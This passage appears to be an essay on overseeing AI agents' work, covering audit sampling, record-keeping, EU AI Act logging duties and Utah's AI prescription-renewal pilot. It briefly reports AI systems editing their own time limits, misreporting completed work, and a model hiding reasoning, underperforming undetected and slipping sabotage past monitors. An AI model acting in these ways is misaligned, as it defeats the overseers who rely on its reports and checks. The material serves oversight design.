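An agent whose error rate is below break-even needs no routine checking, but the overseer has to establish that the rate really is that low. A run of clean audits can do so. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *k* randomly chosen pieces of work all turn out correct is (1 − *q*) to the power *k*. The overseer wants this chance to be at most 5% for an agent right at the break-even rate, which requires

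**k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q₀) ≈ 3 / q₀**

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. With a break-even rate of 0.85%, the company needs 352 clean audits in a row, all on the kind of invoice it wants to stop checking.

Auditing 352 invoices at fifteen minutes each takes 88 hours and is done once, whereas the best routine check takes 716 hours every month. The current invoice agent would almost certainly fail the audit, because at a 2% error rate the 352 invoices would contain about seven errors.

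Many agents that deserve to pass would also fail. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, well below break-even, has only a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. Even at 0.1%, the chance is about 70%. The test protects the company from trusting a bad agent, but it also means the company will often keep checking a good one.

The rule also assumes that the audits catch every error. If the clerk finds only 70% of errors, each clean result is weaker evidence, and the company needs about 500 of them. The result applies only to the version of the agent that was audited, so a new version needs its own audits.

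Stopping checks completely may be unwise even after a pass. The break-even formula counts only what the clerk saves on the invoice she is checking, but an error can also reveal a fault that affects other invoices, like the supplier layout that the agent kept misreading. If each error she finds prevents one more from escaping later, the saving per find rises from 590 minutes to 1,190 and the break-even rate falls to 0.42%. A small continuing sample can therefore save more time than it takes, even when the error rate is too low to justify checking every invoice.

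### When there are too few reviewers

Reviewing an agent's work can take a large part of the time needed to do it by hand. For the 220 publicly released GDPval tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI model's attempt. The review time is how long graders spent judging the work, and a manager deciding whether to use it might be quicker or slower.

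GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes per task. If an expert reviews each attempt and redoes every one that falls short of a professional's, the process is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Lijo points out that this assumes the slowest possible repair. If fixing unsatisfactory attempts took no time, the process would be 3.56 times as fast, and the true figure lies somewhere between. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and better drafts would raise the figure. But as long as someone spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft, even instant, perfect drafts couldn't make the process more than 3.7 times as fast.

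*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports recorded times for the same 220 tasks. Experts who used AI took about 23% less time than experts who didn't, counting time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. That makes them roughly 1.3 times as fast, near the bottom of Lijo's range.

When reviewers are scarce, each minute they spend on one check also delays other work that is waiting for them. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes this delay in a model of checking that was developed separately from Lijo's but leads to the same kind of threshold and the same logarithmic rule. In Lijo's notation, the break-even rate is θκ/(*c* − *R*), where θ (theta) is the value of a minute of a reviewer's time, given the work waiting in the queue.

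Suppose the invoice company has one full-time clerk with 160 hours a month, instead of the 716 it could usefully spend. If she spreads her time evenly, she has just under a minute per invoice and finds about 35 of the 200 errors. One more minute of her time would save almost two minutes elsewhere, so θ is nearly 2 and the break-even rate rises from 0.85% to about 1.65%. Invoices with a 1% chance of error, which were worth a short check before, now get none.

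Bartolucci and Vivo conclude from this that a reviewer can respond sensibly to a long queue and still let through the work that most needs checking, because hard cases and heavy workloads often arrive together, for instance at the end of a quarter. In their numerical example, a shift towards riskier drafts lengthens the queue so much that the threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the size of the effect means little, but its direction is plausible.

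*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

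The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The amount of careful review per person therefore hardly changed as more code arrived.

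The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and He and colleagues found no jump in follow-up fixes. These results rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but neither measure captures outages, hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The flat figures could mean that the lost reviews had never been worth doing, that the automated reviewers replaced them adequately, or that the errors haven't been found yet. The company also paid for AI tools without limits and had many new projects, so it is a favourable case.

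*Execution and Evaluation (2026)* gives a simple way to calculate how quickly coverage falls when output grows but staffing doesn't. If software can handle 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the share of work that gets checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the agent's output then doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share drops to 40%.

Hiring is one answer, but knowing which items are risky can be worth more. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 invoices come from suppliers that use awkward layouts and have an 8% error rate, while the other 8,000 have a 0.5% error rate. The overall rate is still 2%. Under the break-even rule, the clerk would skip the 8,000 and spend 11 minutes on each of the rest. This takes 374 hours instead of 716 and misses 57 errors instead of 85. Finding the risky group is a sampling problem, and the agent's own signals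 may help.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), another preprint by an independent researcher, measured how much review such signals might save. Ahuja ran AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services and estimated how much of the output a person would still have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%. When the models only did the task, the person would have to review all of it, because they had no basis for skipping anything. When the models also had to cite their sources and state their confidence, the share to be reviewed fell to 49%.

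That would halve the clerk's work, but the remaining errors exceeded the limit in 3 of 20 tests on new cases. Most of the documents were also synthetic and cleaner than real ones. On summaries of genuine company filings, the models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct claims from wrong ones, so a clerk who relied on it there would skip wrong claims almost as often as correct ones.

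## Keeping records that a later check can rely on

When an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide, the person checking its work has to rely on the record, possibly months later. By then the person who set up the agent may have left, and the company may have replaced the model. A record is adequate if a stranger could use it to work out what happened without asking the agent or anyone who was there.

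### What the stranger needs

Suppose a supplier writes in December that it is owed $1,000 on a September invoice. The invoice was for $1,200, including $200 in tax, and the agent paid $200. The clerk who investigates has never seen the invoice.

| What the company kept | For this invoice | What it lets the clerk establish |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Pay the total shown on each invoice" | Whether the agent departed from its instruction or the instruction was wrong |
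| The version in use | Exact model, agent software and settings on that day | Which other invoices the same setup processed |
| The inputs as they stood | The invoice file the agent opened and the supplier's account details that day | Whether the source was wrong or the agent misused it |
| Each tool call and its result | The text reader returned $1,000, $200 and $1,200; the agent sent $200 to the payment software; the bank returned a reference number | Where the error entered, and whether the money left |
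| The changes made | Amount paid went from blank to $200 | What to correct, and which old value to restore |
| Any human approval | A colleague approved the day's batch from a list of names and amounts | Who approved the payment and what they could see |

The saved invoice confirms that the supplier is right. The text reader returned all three figures correctly, so the agent made the mistake when it picked the total. The version entry shows when that setup went into use, and therefore how far back the company has to look for similar payments.

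The inputs an agent used are easy to lose because they still seem to be available. If the company had kept only a link to the invoice, and the supplier had since replaced the file with a clearer one, the clerk would be studying a document the agent never saw. Web pages, price lists and ledger entries also change.

The approval entry should include what the approver saw. A colleague who saw only a list of amounts could not have noticed that $200 was the tax. Without that detail, someone reading the entry later would think a second check had taken place when it had not.

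The record of changes also has to cover the agent's own working conditions. Passi and Singh recount a case from tests of The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the finished results might never learn that the limit had changed.

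### The agent's own account

A log can mix entries of very different quality. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, sorts the links in a record by where they come from. The surrounding software writes some links as events happen, a person or a model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest, for instance by citing a source. The links the agent declares are the weakest.

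The payment software would record $200 whatever the agent believed it had paid. The agent's final report might still read "invoice paid in full", and both lines could be in the same file. An agent can be wrong about its own work, as Replit's agent was about the rollback, so a claim that a task is complete needs support from something the agent didn't write, such as the bank's reference number or the output of a test program.

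Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, which developers call a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues point out that this is more text the model produced, so it may not show how the model reached its decision. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored note it never mentions. Passi and Singh add that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and they consider asking an agent to describe its actions a poor substitute for an audit.

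Stated reasoning is still useful as a lead. If the agent wrote that the total is in the lower right-hand box, the clerk can look at the box. She can also rerun the task with a different figure there and see whether the payment changes.

That lead has become less dependable in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled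 for its new Astra model*, calls the change a "substantial decrease".

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In the company's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The difference is a little hard to interpret, because if the flags depended partly on stated reasoning, a model that reveals less of its reasoning would receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

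Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence of sound work, though none of this suggests that an invoice agent is hiding its mistakes. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Linking a figure to its source

Even with a complete log of the invoice run, the clerk still has to work out which document a figure came from and whether that document justifies it. Researchers call the history of where something came from its provenance. Wang and colleagues represent a run as a network of documents, tool results and claims, joined by links labelled with the relations between them. They define nine relations in four families, and each family needs a different kind of check.

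| Family | What a link asserts | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | The agent used a file, produced a figure or updated an entry | Read the software's log |
| Derivation | One piece of content is a transformed version of another | Compare the two |
| Causal | An input triggered a step or shaped how the agent carried it out | Rerun the task with the input removed or changed |
| Semantic | A source supports, contradicts or invalidates a claim | Read both |

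The $200 payment shows why the families have to stay separate. The log shows that the agent opened the invoice, and $200 is printed on it, so the figure plainly came from the right document. Yet the invoice doesn't support $200 as the amount owed. Software that only checks whether a figure appears in the cited source would approve this payment. Wang and colleagues call this an attributable hallucination, meaning a claim with a traceable source that doesn't support it.

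Conversely, a false note in the agent's memory, perhaps that this supplier always prints its total second, could cause the wrong payment without being evidence for anything. The order of events also proves little, because a step may not depend on the one before it.

The survey also suggests having the software mark a link as a "candidate" when content flowed from a document into a claim but the record has no verdict yet on whether the document supports it. A checker then knows which passages to compare with the claim, though she still has to read them.

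Few of the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed combine detailed provenance with several of its uses, such as verification, debugging and recovery. No benchmark in their catalogue tests all of these together. They selected the works by following citations from 15 starting papers, and nobody outside the team repeated their ratings, so they may have missed a suitable system.

They also found little sign of protection against tampering, since the descriptions of the logging systems they examined don't report signatures or other ways to reveal later changes to an entry. Without such protection, a log is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it, which is a problem if the holder is the vendor whose agent made the mistake. An overseer can reduce the risk by sending entries, as they occur, to storage that neither the agent nor its vendor can edit. This also preserves the agent's false statements,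 so it helps only if the log includes evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's examples of these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A company whose agent sorts job applicants may well have to keep these records. The invoice company probably doesn't, because paying suppliers is not on that list.

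Four articles matter most for later checks. They divide the work between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it and usually oversees it.

- Article 12 covers the system's design. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
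- Article 14 covers human oversight. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the requirement that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.
- Article 19 makes providers keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, as activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out.
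- Article 26 gives deployers the same six-month minimum. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page explains. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

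These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them through an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

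The Omnibus leaves the wording of all four articles unchanged, but it allows the Commission to limit requirements in Articles 12, 14 and 19 for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A hiring agent first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for years if its design stayed the same, though few agents go that long without an update. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

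Even where the Act applies, the minimum logging it requires may not be enough to reconstruct a decision. Article 12 specifies the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it describes the purposes of logs but not what they must contain.

Six months can also be too short. Records kept that long would cover the supplier's December complaint about a September invoice but not a complaint the following April. The invoice company would do better to keep its records until suppliers have stopped disputing the year's bills and the auditors have finished with the accounts.

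The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap, because an agent's vendor may hold the logs. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers secure audit rights, including access to records relevant to an incident. Deployers should negotiate these rights before signing the contract.

### Can anyone produce the record?

A company may have a retention policy and still be unable to find a particular record. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that most mid-market companies have such policies but often lack proof that the policies cover their AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. The article gives no data for this, but a company can easily check whether it has this problem.

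In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026), technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes testing records with a "proof drill". A team picks one recent decision that an AI system influenced and tries to assemble its record within a set time. An independent reviewer must then be able to follow the case from start to finish. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, with the limit depending on the risk.

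The file contains mostly the same items as the invoice table, plus the name of the person responsible for review and the reasons for any significant later change. If something is missing, the organisation assigns someone to fix it and runs the drill again. Regulators could ask for the file during an ordinary inspection. Bouzoukas would treat a failure as a sign of weak controls, not as proof of wrongdoing.

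The proposal has no trial results, but it has the advantage of testing the records themselves. A company could improve it by drawing the case at random, because staff who choose their own may pick one with good records. It should also include some older cases, such as a decision from five months ago, to test whether logs are kept as well as whether the software writes them.

One successful drill proves little, because a random drill has an 80% chance of succeeding even if a fifth of the company's records are incomplete. The chance of twelve successes in a row is 0.8¹², or about 7%, so a year of monthly drills would probably expose the problem. Even a perfect file shows only that the company can reconstruct the decision, and someone still has to judge whether the decision was right.

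### Storage, privacy and length

Plain text takes up little storage space. The log from the question about presidents' birthplaces is roughly 45 kilobytes, so 10,000 such logs a month would take up about 450 megabytes. Copies of the invoices would probably take more space, and screenshots or video of an agent using a web browser far more. An overseer who needs to save space can store a document once and link several logs to that fixed copy.

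Privacy is a harder problem, because a full log copies everything the agent read. The invoice company's logs would hold bank details, staff names and perhaps passwords together, where a thief could steal them all at once. The Act's six-month minimum also does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The Regulatory Review suggests restricted access, redaction or structured summaries, provided that a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. For example, the log might show only the last four digits of a bank account, while the payment system holds the full number. A reviewer could normally tell from those digits that the agent used the wrong account, but not if the number were deleted altogether.

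Reading logs costs far more than storing them. At half an hour each, reading 10,000 logs of that length a month would take 5,000 hours. Even if the invoice logs were a tenth as long, reading one would take three minutes, most of the 4.3 minutes the clerk can usefully spend on an invoice.

The company should therefore store the log as labelled entries that people and software can search, rather than as one long text. To check the supplier's complaint, the clerk can then go straight to the payment call, then to the three figures the text reader returned, and then to the invoice. She needs the other entries only if these don't explain the error.

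## Choosing which pieces of work to inspect

When the supplier complained in December, the clerk knew which invoice to inspect. Nobody complains about most of an agent's work, so she has to choose what else to inspect herself. She has time to check 500 of the month's 10,000 invoices. She can draw them at random from the whole month, group them by risk and draw at random from each group, or pick the ones that look suspicious or would be expensive to get wrong. She can also wait for more complaints.

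Suppose again that 2,000 invoices come from suppliers with awkward layouts and have an 8% error rate, while the other 8,000 have a 0.5% error rate. The clerk finds 70% of the errors in the invoices she checks.

| Method | How she picks | Wrong invoices found | What she learns about the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Any 500 | 7 | The overall error rate |
| Random within risk groups | 250 awkward, 250 ordinary | 15 | The overall rate and each group's rate |
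| Targeted | 500 awkward | 28 | Nothing about the ordinary invoices |
| Complaint-driven | Whatever suppliers dispute | Depends on who complains | A minimum number of errors |

A reviewer who spends six minutes on each invoice finds an error about every two hours with targeting and about every seven hours with simple random selection. Targeting is therefore much better if the only aim is to correct errors.

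Targeted inspection can't produce an overall error rate, though. A company that applied the awkward suppliers' 8% error rate to all its invoices would expect 800 wrong invoices when there were actually 200. Targeting can also miss a new problem. If an update to the agent raises the error rate on ordinary invoices from 0.5% to 5%, the company gets 360 more errors a month, but a clerk who checks only awkward invoices sees no change.

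Drawing at random within risk groups, which statisticians call stratified sampling, finds fewer errors than inspecting only the riskiest work, but it still allows an estimate of the overall error rate. The clerk has to weight her results by each group's share of the invoices, because half her sample comes from the riskiest fifth. About 4% of the invoices she opens will be wrong, but the overall rate is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 2%. Splitting her sample of 500 evenly between the two groups makes that estimate about as precise as a simple random sample of 800 would. If the groups turned out to have the same error rate, however, the estimate would be less precise than one from 500 invoices drawn at random from the whole month.

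An overseer can estimate an error rate from any random sample in which every item had a known, nonzero chance of selection, even if the chances were unequal. Financial auditors, for example, sometimes give every dollar the same chance, which makes a $20,000 invoice 20 times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one, and then adjust the estimate for the unequal chances.

Complaints take no effort to collect and often point to real errors, so the clerk should follow them up. But the number of complaints can mislead a manager who uses it to measure quality, because suppliers report some errors more often than others. Suppose they report 60% of underpayments and 5% of overpayments. An agent that makes 100 errors of each kind draws 65 complaints. If a new version makes 20 underpayments and 300 overpayments, complaints fall to 27 while errors rise from 200 to 320.

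As a sensible compromise, the clerk can reserve part of her time for a random sample. If she checks 150 invoices drawn from the whole month and 350 from the awkward suppliers, she finds about 22 errors instead of 28. But she now has a chance of noticing the bad update, because the ordinary invoices in her random sample will contain about six errors instead of the usual zero or one.

Software should pick the invoices at random from the payment system's list after the agent has finished. If the list came from the agent, an invoice it had failed to report could never be picked. Taking every twentieth invoice usually works, but the sample is skewed if the invoices follow a repeating pattern, such as one large supplier sending its bills in batches of twenty.

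### Accepting or rejecting a day's work

Sometimes the overseer doesn't need an error rate, only a decision on whether today's payments can go out. In acceptance sampling, the inspector takes a random sample from a batch and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of faults. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked on this method for manufactured parts in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), and later published tables of ready-made plans.

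Suppose the company holds each day's 500 payments while the clerk inspects 50 of them. If at most one is wrong, she corrects it and releases the batch. If two or more are wrong, she inspects the other 450 as well. The chance that she accepts the batch is

**(1 − q)⁵⁰ + 50 × q × (1 − q)⁴⁹**

where the first term is the chance of finding no wrong invoices and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. The table assumes that she recognises every error she sees.

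| Agent's error rate | Batches accepted | Invoices inspected | Invoices released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 74% | 34% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 28% | 75% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 3% | 97% | 0.3% |

Fewer errors get out when the agent gets 10% of invoices wrong than when it gets 1% wrong, because the higher error rate triggers a full inspection almost every day. The released error rate peaks at about 1.5%, when the agent gets a little over 3% of invoices wrong. Dodge and Romig called this peak the average outgoing quality limit. It lets the company cap the long-run share of wrong payments without knowing the agent's error rate, provided the clerk actually carries out the full inspections.

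ISO 2859-1, the international standard for this kind of inspection, contains the same plan. Under its ordinary settings, with an "acceptance quality limit" of 1%, an inspector checks 50 items from a batch of 281 to 500 and accepts the batch if they find no more than one fault. The limit is the worst average error rate that the buyer will tolerate over a long series of batches. The plan still accepts more than a quarter of batches in which 5% of the items are wrong, so the limit is not a guarantee about each batch.

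The standard makes up for some of this by using the history of earlier batches. If inspectors reject two out of five or fewer consecutive batches, they switch to a stricter test, and they return to the normal one after accepting five in a row. If they reject a total of five batches under the stricter test, they stop accepting work until the supplier has fixed the cause. For an AI agent, that would mean taking it off the job.

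Acceptance sampling helps only if some batches are worse than others. If the agent gets 2% wrong every day, the clerk inspects about 3,400 invoices a month and catches 68 errors, or two per hundred inspections, the same rate as a simple random sample. When she finds two errors in a day, it is only by chance, and the 450 invoices she then opens are no worse than usual.

Now suppose the same 200 errors are spread unevenly, with a 1% error rate on 18 days and 11% on the two days when a troublesome supplier sends its bills. The clerk accepts most of the good batches and almost certainly rejects both bad ones. She inspects only about 2,600 invoices and catches 124 errors. The company should therefore batch work so that items likely to go wrong together are in the same batch, for instance by keeping different versions of the agent in separate batches.

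Missed errors weaken the plan in two ways. A clerk who finds only 70% of errors accepts 47% of batches with a 5% error rate, instead of the 28% she would accept if she found every error. When she rejects a batch and inspects all of it, she still misses 30% of its errors.

### Dodge's continuous plan

Some work never forms a batch, because each item goes out as soon as the agent finishes it. In *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943), Dodge gave a procedure for this case with two settings, a run length *i* and a sampling share *f*:

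1. Inspect every item in the order in which it arrives, and correct any errors.
2. Once *i* items in a row have been sound, switch to inspecting a random share *f*.
3. As soon as an inspected item is wrong, correct it and go back to step 1.

To find the workload, take one full cycle. Let *P* = (1 − *q*)^*i*, the chance that *i* items in a row are sound. Full inspection lasts for (1 − *P*)/(*qP*) items on average, and sampling then lasts for 1/(*fq*) items before an inspection turns up an error. With *i* = 100, *f* = 10% and an error rate of 2%, the clerk inspects about 327 invoices in a row. Another 500 then go through, of which she inspects 50. She has opened 377 out of 827, or 46%. In general, the long-run share inspected is

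**f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^i)**

| Agent's error rate | Invoices inspected | Invoices passed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.3% |

Escaped errors peak at about 1.1%, when the agent's error rate is close to 2%. The invoice agent's error rate is almost exactly at this worst point. Even so, about 109 wrong invoices a month get through, compared with 180 under a simple 10% sample with perfect inspection. The improvement comes from the clerk inspecting more than four times as many invoices.

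The plan's main advantage is that it responds quickly when the agent gets worse. While the clerk is sampling 10% of the work, she has a one-in-ten chance of inspecting each error, so on average nine get past her before she catches one and returns to full inspection. That average is the same whether the errors arrive within an hour or over a month.

The formula assumes that inspection catches every error and that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one invoice doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. Neither assumption can be relied on. If the clerk catches only 70% of the errors in the invoices she inspects, she mistakes some bad runs for good ones, so the share of invoices she inspects falls from 46% to 31% and the rate of escaped errors rises from 1.1% to almost 1.6%.

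Errors that depend on one another can do more damage. In the worst case, the agent makes no mistakes during full inspection and gets everything wrong once sampling begins. Each cycle then has 100 correct invoices and about ten wrong ones, nine of which pass uninspected, so 8.2% of all invoices get through with an error. This could happen if easy suppliers bill early in the month and difficult ones late. An agent that could tell when someone was checking everything might also produce this pattern, which is a reason not to give it that information.

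Both plans also need staff who can drop other work. The clerk with 50 hours a month can't spend days opening every invoice, and an overworked reviewer will be tempted to declare the run complete early. If no one is free, the company should hold the agent's payments until someone is.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic start using an AI system to renew prescriptions, with a plan to reduce physicians' checks in stages. The patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. The system either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

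The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | What physicians review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal decision for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
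| Two | Every renewal decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of all renewals | Monthly |

Some press accounts describe the 250 as prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement specifies patients, as does *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase.

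The difference matters because the system may renew about 190 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners. With 250 patients, that averages little more than one per drug, so the system could do well overall in phase one and still handle a particular drug badly. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, and reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would have required more than 2,000 reviews.

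Phase three combines several ways of choosing which cases to review. Physicians review a monthly sample and also analyse the cases that the system escalated, which is a form of targeting. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review. The agreement calls the monthly sample "structured" without explaining how it will be drawn, though officials have since called it random.

A simple random sample would be mostly common drugs, and a mistake with a blood thinner can do far more harm than one with vitamin D. Grouping the drugs by risk and sampling at random from each group would suit this list better.

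Even a proper random sample would be slow to reveal rare but serious errors. If the system makes one serious error a month, a 5% sample has a 46% chance of including at least one within a year, and a 10% sample has a 72% chance. A patient may also finish a 30-day supply before a monthly review takes place.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system had gone live. In a letter of 20 April, it recommended suspending the program immediately. It argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, in which a practitioner reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and new drug interactions, and checks that the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

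The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that the system must make a full clinical assessment in all three phases, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. Medical professionals had also reviewed the plan before the launch. Officials invited the board to review the pilot's data with them.

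That was a fair reason to let phase one continue. It's a weaker answer to the board's main concern, which is renewals that no practitioner has assessed beforehand. Those renewals begin in phase two.

The *JAMA Health Forum* commentary points out that physicians use an expiring prescription as an occasion to bring patients in and check on other health problems. Those visits could disappear even if every renewal were correct, so no sample of renewals would reveal the loss. The agreement limits the number of renewals a patient can get without seeing a clinician, which should reduce the problem.

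Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* reports that Doctronic's founders argue the current system is the bigger risk, because patients go without medicine when they can't renew it in time. Reviewing everything before release does make patients wait. But about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page acknowledged that the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, and also reported no serious safety incidents.

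### How often physicians agreed with the system

In May the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the rest were overcautious.

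A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first hadn't approved. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%. The higher figure is biased in the system's favor, because a second opinion given only on disagreements can raise the rate but never lower it. A second review of the approved renewals might also have found objections.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a better comparison by reporting that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. It also describes the risk in most disagreements as mild.

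All these rates come from a small number of patients, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. They also judged each case on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. The state has since started an independent evaluation. It has also removed one drug from the list, according to the slides, or two, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

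About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The 12-month agreement was due to end in late October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension the agreement allows.

### When to move to lighter checks

The agreement names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass marks. It also has nothing like Dodge's automatic return to full inspection, so if phase three went badly, state officials would have to decide what to do.

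Dodge's rule would need adjusting before anyone could use it here. If every disagreement counted as an error, the system would need 100 agreements in a row to leave full review. That would take nearly 140,000 renewals on average at 91% agreement, and fewer than 700 at 97%. For work that involves judgement, the overseer has to decide which disagreements count as errors before choosing *i* and *f*. Counting only those that could have harmed the patient would be a reasonable start.

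Utah set clearer conditions for a later pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before release and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month. To move to the next phase, the app's decisions must agree with physicians' at least 95% of the time, and it must miss no "hard stops" (patients who shouldn't receive the drug), according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's system would fall short of the 95% threshold at its 91% agreement rate but meet it at its 97% rate, so the rule needs to specify whose agreement counts.

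With one prescription per patient, 100 patients are enough to screen out a clearly weak system. If physicians would agree with a system 90% of the time in the long run, it has only a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100, although at 93% the chance is 29%. The hard-stop condition is easier to pass by luck, because only patients who shouldn't get the drug can test it. If the first 100 patients include ten of them, a system that misses one in five such patients in the long run still has an 11% chance of catching all ten.

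## How well people find errors in finished AI work

Once the clerk has picked an invoice, she still has to notice what is wrong with it. The earlier examples mostly assumed that she finds 70% of the errors in the invoices she inspects, but her actual detection rate will depend partly on how she checks each invoice.

| What the clerk does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the payment entry | Odd values, such as a payment dated next year | A wrong figure that looks normal |
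| Compares the entry with the invoice | A wrong amount, supplier or date | A forged invoice |
| Redoes part of the work | Mistakes in calculation or judgement | Mistakes she would make too |
| Runs a test, such as whether the payment equals the net price plus tax | Any breach of a rule that someone has written down | Anything the rules don't cover |
| Reads the record | Skipped steps, wrong files, improvised shortcuts | False statements that the agent wrote into the log |

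The $200 payment behind the December complaint looks ordinary on its own, so a reviewer reading the entry wouldn't notice the error, but comparing the payment with the $1,200 invoice would reveal it within seconds.

All five methods miss an invoice that the agent never processed, because there is no payment to inspect. To find it, the clerk has to start from the invoices suppliers sent and look for matching payments. Financial auditors check in both directions for this reason.

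### Three studies of people checking an agent

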